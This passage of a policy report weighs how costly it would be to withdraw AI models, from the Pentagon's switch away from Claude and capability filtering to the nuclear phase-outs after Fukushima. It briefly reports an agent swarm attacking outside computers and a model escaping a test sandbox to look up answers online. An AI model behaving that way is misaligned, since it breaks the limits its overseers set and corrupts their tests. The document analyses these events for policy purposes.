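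Installing a different model takes only minutes, but staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network "takes months and months and months". So at least part of the delay came from the Pentagon's own procedures, which would slow the replacement of any software. Users also had to learn the new model's weaknesses, because people who knew from experience which of Claude's answers to check might look for the wrong mistakes in its successor's.

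The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal took a little over seven months.

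Two court rulings had little effect on the timing, and neither required the Pentagon to keep Claude. In August a federal judge in California struck down the government's blacklisting of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

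This is fairly good evidence that a determined government can remove a model it relies on, even in wartime, but weaker evidence that it loses little by doing so. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to say the switch had gone well.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models rather than trying to do without AI, and its use of AI grew in the meantime. At the end of August, it added ChatGPT and Grok to the AI portal for its unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in work they had not run through AI at least once.

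When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people were attached to GPT-4o when OpenAI first removed it, since ChatGPT had been steering users toward newer models for six months.

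When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users had a capable replacement throughout, so lost productivity can't explain much of the protest. OpenAI restored the model because a fairly small group cared a lot and doing so cost the company little. The decision would have been harder if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because it was dangerous.

### One supplier or AI in general

Michael said that, regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, relying on a single model had been a mistake. Many companies are reaching the same conclusion. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) quotes an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the company's approach. Microsoft's AI products run on a common "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and Microsoft can switch between different companies' models within it.

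Thompson had expected AI companies to have a stronger hold on their customers. He had argued that agents work best when the same company builds the model and the harness, and his main example was a Microsoft product built around Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Nadella then told him that this arrangement was temporary. Thompson has since built a harness and found it difficult but possible.

If software that lets companies switch AI suppliers becomes common, governments will find it easier to order the withdrawal of one dangerous model. But a general shutdown might become harder, because a company that can always switch has less need to keep a manual process ready or train people to run it.

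Custom software could have a similar effect. AI agents have made it much cheaper for a firm to write its own programs instead of renting them. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) argues that a firm doing this owns its code but depends on an outside AI provider to develop it. By a common rule of thumb that Klotz cites, 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost goes on running, fixing and improving it after the first version is written. If AI agents do that work too, a rollback could leave a firm with working software that nobody on its staff understands well enough to repair.

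Klotz makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how many firms are in this position. Klotz also expects firms to keep buying the systems they most need to be reliable, such as core banking software. But the suppliers of those systems are adding AI as well, so buying from them doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

### Doing without AI for a while

Very few people have had to give up AI without getting another model in its place. In an early example, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI on March 31, 2023, to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until April 28.

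In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy during the country's ban on ChatGPT with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. They used data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made much more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

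The recovery is therefore weak evidence of how well programmers worked without ChatGPT, since many of them may have been using it again. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky with data on more than 36,000 users, found a more complicated result. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so hardly anyone had forgotten how to program without it. The clearer lesson is that a country that blocks a service still running elsewhere should expect many users to find a way back to it. They could not do that if the company shut the service down everywhere.

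Outages take a service away from everyone, but not for long. In June 2025, ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours, so even someone who had paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both at once.

These outages annoyed a lot of people, but most work can wait a few hours. They are a poor guide to a shutdown lasting months, when postponed work would pile up and firms would have to hire people or revive old methods. A short outage is a more serious test where work can't wait, as in an emergency room, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in those places.

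### Loss of skill

Even firms that keep their staff and old equipment can find it hard to go back to working without AI if people become worse at the work they have shared with it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines whether using AI affected doctors' unaided work at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics began using AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

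Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95 percent confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A fall that large in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational, so other changes over the same period could explain it. The doctors may have come to expect a prompt and searched less carefully without one. They may also have been busier, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was still a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced.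 Since AI of this kind usually raises detection rates, this suggests that something other than AI use changed, and there may have been fewer adenomas to find.

If AI did cause the decline, regular practice may protect skills less well than its supporters hope. In the later period, the study's doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than the 20 percent that preserved most human ability in the model from *The enrichment paradox*, and their detection rate fell anyway. The researchers did not test whether it recovered once the doctors stopped using AI. If recovery is quick, a rollback might harm patients for only a few weeks, but a slow recovery would prolong that harm long after the AI was gone.

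## Whether AI's valuable capabilities are also its dangerous ones

Making a deployed AI system safe disrupts its users less if the developer can remove only the dangerous part. Suppose a bank gets 100 units of value a year from a model, and 5 of them come from an ability that could also help someone attack a power grid. If the developer can remove that ability and leave the rest, the bank loses 5 units. If the developer can't separate it from the model's other abilities, the bank may lose most of the 100. In the worst case, the models that firms come to depend on most are also the ones a government would most want to stop.

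Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that damage grows with productivity. Anthropic's recent test results are consistent with this assumption. The company sells one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all paying customers, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to approved users. The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and compare two versions released about ten weeks apart.

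| What the test measures | Model | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | Fable | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Long software engineering tasks | Fable | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Designing proteins that attach to a chosen target | Mythos | 79.1% | 85.1% |
| Finding software flaws that others had already published | Mythos | 78.3% | 89.6% |

Scores for useful and worrying capabilities rose together. This doesn't prove that they have to, because a developer that improves everything at once would get the same result. Removing one ability and measuring the effect on the others would be more informative, but few developers have published such a test.

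### Long autonomous work

The freelance test in the first row is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard at the time, compared with 41.3 percent a year later. The index measures economic value fairly directly, although a client would still have to check which four projects in ten were good enough.

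Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for engineering work that lasts days, with one agent directing hundreds of others. The persistence that customers pay for is also dangerous, as it was in the swarm that attacked outside computers in 2026. In a milder case that August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox to look up the answers online. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

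Developers can't remove persistence from an agent and still sell it for work that takes days. Instead, they try to make the agent work around broken tools but not around security controls. OpenAI had some success with this when it retrained its long-running model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model improved in both capability and conduct.

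So an AI's conduct can improve as its ability grows, which is encouraging. But the improvement is only as reliable as the tests that measure it, and the AI still has the ability to do harm if its training fails in a situation nobody tested. Tighter permissions protect more dependably, but they directly reduce the AI's value, since an agent that can't open a firm's accounts can't manage them.

### Finding software flaws

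A model that finds flaws in code is useful to the people who maintain it. In the first two months of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders of important software, partners using an early Mythos model found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A Mozilla engineer told Pogorelec's publication that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in scans of the Firefox browser.

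Attackers and defenders can both use the software flaws that AI finds, which is why Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use." One possible dividing line is between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the program that takes advantage of it. Since version 5.1, Fable has let anyone search source code for flaws, but its safeguards still block exploits. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that draft Chinese export rules would draw a similar line, banning the export of AI tools that generate malware but only restricting the export of tools that find flaws.

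Defensive and offensive security work overlap. Security teams often write an exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first, and finding a flaw is part of carrying out an attack.

Moonshot has published the most useful experiment on removing hacking ability altogether. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run or modify it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose steadily during training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

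It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code that the model chose. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the removal and 33.3 percent for the older K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

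The new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3 if the material that most obviously taught hacking had not been removed. The removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so most of the gain probably came from getting better at programming in general. The released model fails twice as often as it would have without the removal, in 19 percent of tasks instead of 9.5 percent. That would be a real handicap for an attacker with one chance at one target, but attackers usually have many chances and many targets.

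The experiment may understate the effect of removal, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and so kept whatever the base had already learned about security. It also leaves uncertain how much coding ability was lost. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so removal clearly didn't ruin its coding. Comparing the two versions on ordinary coding would show whether it lost anything.

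Moonshot said only that it did not want freely available models to push the limits of hacking ability. By that standard it succeeded, since its own figures put DeepSeek's rival open model higher, at 85.7 percent. But an attacker who wants a more capable model can download DeepSeek's instead. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, especially teams with old code that hardly anyone reviews, and that such abilities should spread gradually. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that 81 percent is still high for a model anyone can download.

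### Biological design

Amodei expects medicine to bring AI's largest humanitarian benefits. *Policy on the AI Exponential* predicts many more drug candidates, including some for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully. Protein design, in the third row of the table, is one of the skills involved, because many drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that someone could use a model to make a biological weapon. It judged in September that its model had reached the lower one, meaning the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher one, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. A drug company would pay a great deal for a model that could replace rare experts in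 biology, so at the higher threshold the valuable capability could be nearly the same as the dangerous one.

Valuable and dangerous capabilities look easier to separate at the lower threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small language model to decide which of these to discard. The trained models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

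The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions chosen to stand in for dangerous knowledge, and their unrelated abilities showed no decline. The knowledge was also hard to put back, even when the researchers retrained the models on as much as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of retraining.

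This worked far better than Moonshot's attempt with hacking, probably in part because the filter targeted facts. A model can't easily work out an obscure laboratory result it has never read about, whereas one that programs well can work out a lot about breaking programs. But unlike Moonshot, O'Brien and colleagues also filtered from the start, and their models were roughly 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. A larger model might reconstruct more of what the filter removed.

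The study also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An agent that browses the web could therefore recover some of what its training left out. Vaccine developers also need abilities related to the filtered material, not just the "unrelated abilities". Filtering out facts about dangerous viruses hinders a virology laboratory far more than an accounting firm, and it may do little to limit a general skill such as protein design.

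Anthropic instead blocks requests, and it has had trouble making the blocks narrow. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, because too many were harmless, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Even in version 5.2, the safeguards stop most biology research tasks and pass them to an older, less capable model. This causes little trouble for most customers, but research biologists have to apply for special access.

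### AI research

Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 for work in which a model runs an experiment, changes something and tries again until a score improves. A bank could use this to improve its fraud detection, and a frontier developer could use it to build the next frontier model. The second use is why Amodei includes automated research among the four risks he thinks regulators should test for. The other three are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and faster AI research could bring all of them closer.

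In its September system card, Anthropic rated this risk as low because the model was still well below its own researchers and engineers in ability, and METR's outside tests supported this. In its later filing for investors, the company said it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The two statements are compatible, because a model can double a team's pace without being able to replace anyone on it. This suggests that the ability to replace researchers is a poor early warning of such acceleration.

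Developers have hardly tried to separate the ability to do AI research from a model's other capabilities. The safeguards that Anthropic describes for Fable cover cybersecurity and biology, not AI research. Removing machine learning papers from the training data would probably achieve little, because AI research is mostly programming, statistics and patience, and Moonshot's result suggests that a model that is strong at programming recovers most of a related skill. Developers also have less reason to separate out this ability than the ability to help make biological weapons, because they are its main users.

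Dangerous AI may be easier to identify by who uses it than by what it can do. A fraud-detection model needs far less computing power than a frontier training run, so the inspectors proposed by MIRI researcher Barnett could often tell them apart without looking inside the model.

### Deciding who gets the dangerous version

Anthropic has used access limits more than any other method. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, and in June it added about 150 more. Anthropic said a general release would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. It also expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and it wanted defenders to fix their software before then.

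One week after that statement, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

The current terms for cybersecurity appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and each tier includes Mythos models:

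| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

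Applicants must prove their identity, and Anthropic generally keeps records of their use to look for abuse. It bans extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage in every tier, and it can withdraw access at any time. Large customers outside the program can have Mythos scan their code through a separate product that returns only findings and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies offering this product by arguing that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly.

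Some security experts object to the whole arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it let one company decide who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever made, and that some open-source developers wanted every defender to have the tool.

In seven months, access has expanded from about 50 chosen organizations to any individual security researcher who passes the checks. Fable's safeguards have also become less intrusive, and version 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic attributes this to fewer false alarms and considers the protection as strong as before. That is plausible, because blocking a harmless request protects nobody. But customers complain only about safeguards that are too strict, so commercial pressure mostly favors loosening them.

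Limiting access also leaves the ability in the model. When NIST, the US standards agency, compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, it had the American models' safeguards turned off to measure everything they could do. A dishonest employee or a thief who copied a model could turn off its safeguards too. Access limits don't help if the danger is the model's own behavior. If a model never learned an ability, a thief can't use it without retraining the model. But defenders can't use it either, whereas access limits let a hospital's security team use an ability that criminals can't.

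Access limits have a large advantage for a government that wants to stop a dangerous use quickly. Closing the verification program would take a useful tool away from security teams and some biologists, but everyone else could carry on. This works only if the government trusts the barrier between the two versions. In the summer of 2026, a US export control directive suspended all access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers who used Fable for ordinary programming also lost access until Anthropic was able to restore it.

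## Nuclear reactor shutdowns after Fukushima

Japan and Germany have shut down a technology that their economies relied on. Before March 2011, Japan had 54 nuclear reactors, which supplied about 30 percent of its electricity, and the government planned to build more. Germany had 17, which supplied about 22 percent. Energy is a standard example of entrenchment because of carbon lock-in, so the reactors were hard to shut down. Yet all of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Germany closed eight almost immediately and the last three in April 2023.

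Both shutdowns closed reactors that were already in use, whereas a pause on frontier AI development would be more like a ban on building new ones. Germany's newest reactor dated from 1989, and the country had in practice stopped building them, so its dependence on nuclear power had not grown in the two decades before 2011. This made the later closures easier.

### How Japan's reactors went offline

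On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. About 150,000 people left their homes.

Japan's reactors shut down gradually, without a government order to close the whole fleet. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked one utility to stop its Hamaoka plant, which stands in an earthquake zone, and the company agreed although Kan had no legal power to require it. The other reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months. Each then stayed off because the government had added new safety tests and because utilities by custom seek the local governor's consent before restarting. The last reactor stopped on May 5, 2012. Two restarted that July, after the government warned of power shortages around Osaka, and ran until September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015.

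Japan halted its reactors largely by default, because a reactor needed approval to restart and for several years hardly anyone would give it.

The earthquake had also damaged plants that burned coal, oil and gas, and the Tokyo area had rolling blackouts in the first weeks. That summer the government ordered large users in Tokyo and the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15 percent. Some factories moved work to weekends, and Tokyo's peak demand was 18 percent below the previous year's. Utilities brought old oil and gas plants back into service and bought fuel abroad. Imports of liquefied natural gas rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2012.

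Japan's economy ministry estimated the extra fuel cost at about 3.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2013, or roughly 0.7 percent of national income. Cheaper oil or a stronger yen would have lowered the figure. The sum is large, but much smaller than one might expect from the loss of 30 percent of the country's electricity supply.

### Germany's slower exit

In June 2001, a decade before the Fukushima accident, the German government agreed with the owners of the country's nuclear plants to phase out nuclear power gradually (Money.pl, *Niemcy popełniły błąd*, 2026). In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later, days after the accident, it ordered the oldest reactors to stop for three months. Parliament then made eight closures permanent and set closing dates for the other nine reactors, the last at the end of 2022. The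 final three ran three and a half months longer because Russia had cut gas supplies.

*Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2020) estimates what replaced the lost electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2019, including demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of each power plant. They then used the model to predict what each plant would produce with and without the phase-out. Its predictions were rough for a single hour but explained about 96 percent of the variation in plants' annual operating rates.

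| Electricity, March 2011 to 2019 (TWh a year) | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 82.7 | 139.1 | −56.4 |
| Hard coal | 99.7 | 82.6 | +17.1 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 155.0 | 148.6 | +6.4 |
| Gas | 37.2 | 30.8 | +6.4 |
| Oil | 9.7 | 7.9 | +1.8 |
| Wind and solar | 110.9 | 95.9 | +15.0 |
| Net exports | 18.1 | 32.1 | −14.0 |

The replacements come to slightly more than the loss because the model predicts each plant's output separately. The wind and solar figure is an assumption about how much extra investment the phase-out prompted. Much of the gap closed because Germany, which remained a net exporter of electricity, sold less to its neighbors. *Green governments* (2020) likewise attributes the ease of the 2011 closures to Germany's good connections with the European power market.

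### Estimates of the human cost

Replacing nuclear power led to deaths as well as higher costs. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of these deaths for Japan. Imported fuel raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions, with larger increases where utilities had relied more on nuclear power. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

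The 2019 version concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That comparison was fragile because it relied on an earlier count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Fukushima prefecture's count of deaths from the disaster's aftermath has since passed 2,300, though some of these people were fleeing the tsunami's damage rather than radiation. The claim no longer appears in the abstract of the 2021 journal version. The comparison is also the wrong way to judge the decision, because closing the other reactors could not undo the Fukushima accident. Deaths from the shutdown should instead be weighed against deaths from accidents that might have happened if those reactors had kept running.

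He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found a much larger effect in hot weather. They compared regions and periods with different official electricity-saving targets and found that deaths rose under stricter targets, mainly because people used less air conditioning. People cut back mostly in response to public appeals rather than higher prices. The news site Context reports their estimate as about 7,710 additional deaths a year, mostly among people over 65.

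The two Japanese estimates can both be right, since one covers deaths in cold weather from higher electricity prices and the other covers deaths in hot weather from appeals to save electricity. The heat deaths are harder to blame on the shutdown alone, because the government could have asked shops and offices to save more and told elderly people to keep cool. Both studies find that people died because they used less electricity. If supply had stayed plentiful and cheap, most of these deaths would not have occurred, though burning more fossil fuel would still have polluted the air.

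Air pollution accounts for most of the estimated cost in Germany. Jarvis's central estimate is about 700 additional deaths a year from coal pollution, valued at €1.8 billion, and €1.2 billion in higher electricity supply costs. The total of €3 billion a year is about €37 per resident. Wholesale electricity prices rose by about 3 percent. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 22.7 million tonnes a year. The cost total leaves out climate damage because the European Union caps emissions from power plants, so other countries should have emitted less. At €50 a tonne, the extra carbon dioxide would have added about €1.1 billion.

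These estimates have changed a great deal. The first version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost at about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* gives the pollution part as $8.7 billion, or $7.9 million per death. The 2020 version implies about €2.6 million per death. Between the two versions, estimated deaths fell by about a third, but the value placed on each one fell by much more. Under other assumptions about health damage and renewable energy, the total in the 2020 version ranges from €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion. The journal version by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

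*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, gives an even higher estimate, attributing 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the phase-out by March 2026. The annual averages, about 1,600 deaths and 63 million tonnes, are higher partly because they include the later closures. The estimate also seems to assume that coal replaced nearly all of the lost nuclear output, which the table above contradicts for the years to 2019.

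Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out was worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €300 billion. The closures cost €3 billion a year, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce the annual chance of such an accident by at least 1 percentage point. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, which suggests a chance of about 0.1 percent a year for the 11 reactors that Germany closed by 2019. The conclusion would change if an accident cost ten times as much or if these reactors were much more dangerous than average, but there is little reason to think either is true.

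Most Germans disagreed with this verdict or had never heard it. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent supported the phase-out. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident more easily than deaths from air pollution, which nobody can trace to a particular power plant. The two countries' experience is evidence against the idea that a society will always keep a technology it depends on, although in Germany's case the technology was probably worth keeping.

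### Restarts in Japan, regrets in Germany

Japan kept most of its reactors intact and has slowly been restarting them. A new regulator, set up in 2012, issued stricter standards in 2013 for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power, so utilities knew what they had to build before they could apply to restart. Fifteen reactors have restarted since 2011, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Owners have chosen to dismantle more than 20 of the original 54 reactors.

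The fifteenth reactor to restart was unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, in January 2026 after almost 14 years offline. The plant belongs to TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator approved the reactor's design in 2017 but later barred the plant from operating because of security lapses, and the governor did not consent to the restart until November 2025. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the restart helped Japan meet demand during a global oil crisis. The government also expects data centers for generative AI to need more electricity, and in July 2026 it announced plans to replace two to five reactors in the 2040s.

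Progress on restarting reactors was uneven in late 2026. The operator of Hamaoka, the plant that Kan had asked to stop, had falsified data on how well the plant would withstand earthquakes. On September 14 the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned. In November TEPCO delayed the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa (Paraskova, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, 2026). The delay will last more than a year because a facility to protect the reactor from terrorist attacks is behind schedule, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). Hokkaido's Tomari plant is due to restart in 2027. Three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will fill their spent fuel pools within about five years.

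Some German politicians have reconsidered the country's exit from nuclear power, but the closures have become hard to reverse. The far-right party AfD proposed a return to nuclear power in March 2026 (Central News Agency, 2026). Former plant managers asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz to consider restarting the last three reactors, which produced about 32 TWh a year, according to Vesti.az. Even Robert Habeck, the Green minister who oversaw the final closures, has said that reactors left running could have supplied more electricity cheaply (*Robert Habeck*). But the owners have been dismantling the plants, and demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025. The commentary *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft* discusses a study that found old reactors could restart in about four years, and argues that the cost would outweigh the benefit.

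Japan paid for years to maintain idle reactors, which kept open the option to restart them. This was option value in David's sense. Germany avoided that expense, but made its shutdown about as hard to reverse as nuclear power had been to give up.

### What made a halt possible, and how AI differs

Before the accident, Merkel's government judged that German reactors were safe enough to run for longer. Within a week, people's estimate of the danger had jumped, although the reactors had not changed. This resembles the version of the earlier invented example in which an accident in year 5 makes a halt worth its cost. AI has had no comparable event, since even the agent swarm's attack in 2026 did very little damage. After an accident at one nuclear plant, a country can still close its others, but the worst AI disasters that people fear might leave nobody able to respond.

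Electricity from coal also works the same way as electricity from uranium. German households did not have to buy new equipment or learn anything, and Japan had idle plants that it could restart. In this respect the shutdowns were more like the Pentagon's replacement of Claude with other models than like a general shutdown of AI, for which nobody keeps manual skills and older software in reserve the way utilities keep spare power plants. Neither country tried to do without electricity. Japan came closest when it persuaded people to use less, and that reduction had by far the highest estimated death toll.

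Utilities have spare plants partly because reactors often stop. Genkai 3 in southern Japan went offline on June 30, 2026, for a regular inspection and did not restart until October 27 (Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*). A grid that can't run for four months without one of its reactors will fail in an ordinary year. Companies that rent AI models have no such routine outages, though a regulator could create them by requiring critical services to run without their main model for a few weeks each year.

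Governments could stop the reactors because they knew where every one was, and each needed a license. Their legal powers were weaker than they looked, since German courts later ruled that the three-month order had been unlawful for the Biblis plant, and the government eventually agreed to pay the four nuclear companies about €2.4 billion for the phase-out. But owners who disagreed with an order could not hide a reactor or move it abroad. The largest AI training runs are similarly hard to hide or move, but copies of finished models are not. Japan's reactors also stayed off by default because they needed approval to restart, whereas AI developers in most places can continue without anyone's approval.

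AI also has no good equivalent of local consent. A Japanese governor represents people who live near the reactor and would have to flee if it failed. A town can refuse to host a data center, but the model will then run in another town, and the people it might harm could live anywhere.

The phase-out had benefits that partly offset the reactor owners' losses. The four companies that owned Germany's reactors opposed it, but Jarvis points out that they also owned many coal and gas plants. Across the industry, annual profits rose by about €240 million at lignite plants and €180 million at hard coal plants. Keeping the reactors would also have meant paying for upgrades and a tax on nuclear fuel. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business that would earn more if frontier development stopped. Google and Microsoft are closer to the German utilities' position because they could keep renting out their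 data centers.

The biggest difference from AI is that neither Japan nor Germany needed its rivals to stop. Closing a German reactor removed the danger from that reactor, whatever France did with its own. France's reactors could still have spread radiation across the border, but Germany's exit did not make them more dangerous, and France could even sell Germany electricity. A country that halted frontier AI alone would still face most of the danger. Japan and Germany show that a government can accept the domestic losses from a halt, but they don't show whether several governments would accept them together.

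Resuming AI development could also differ from restarting a reactor. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 produces about as much power as it did before it stopped, and it has better defenses. After a long pause, AI developers might have faster chips and better algorithms, so their first new models could be a much bigger step than the ones they had postponed. They would also want to restart as badly as any utility, and the false earthquake data from Hamaoka is a reason not to rely on developers' own safety tests when deciding whether to let them resume.

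## Social media: harms recognized after the platforms were entrenched

People adopted social media long before anyone had good evidence about whether it harmed them, so it is a closer parallel to the fear about AI than nuclear power is. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. The share of American adults using social media rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*.

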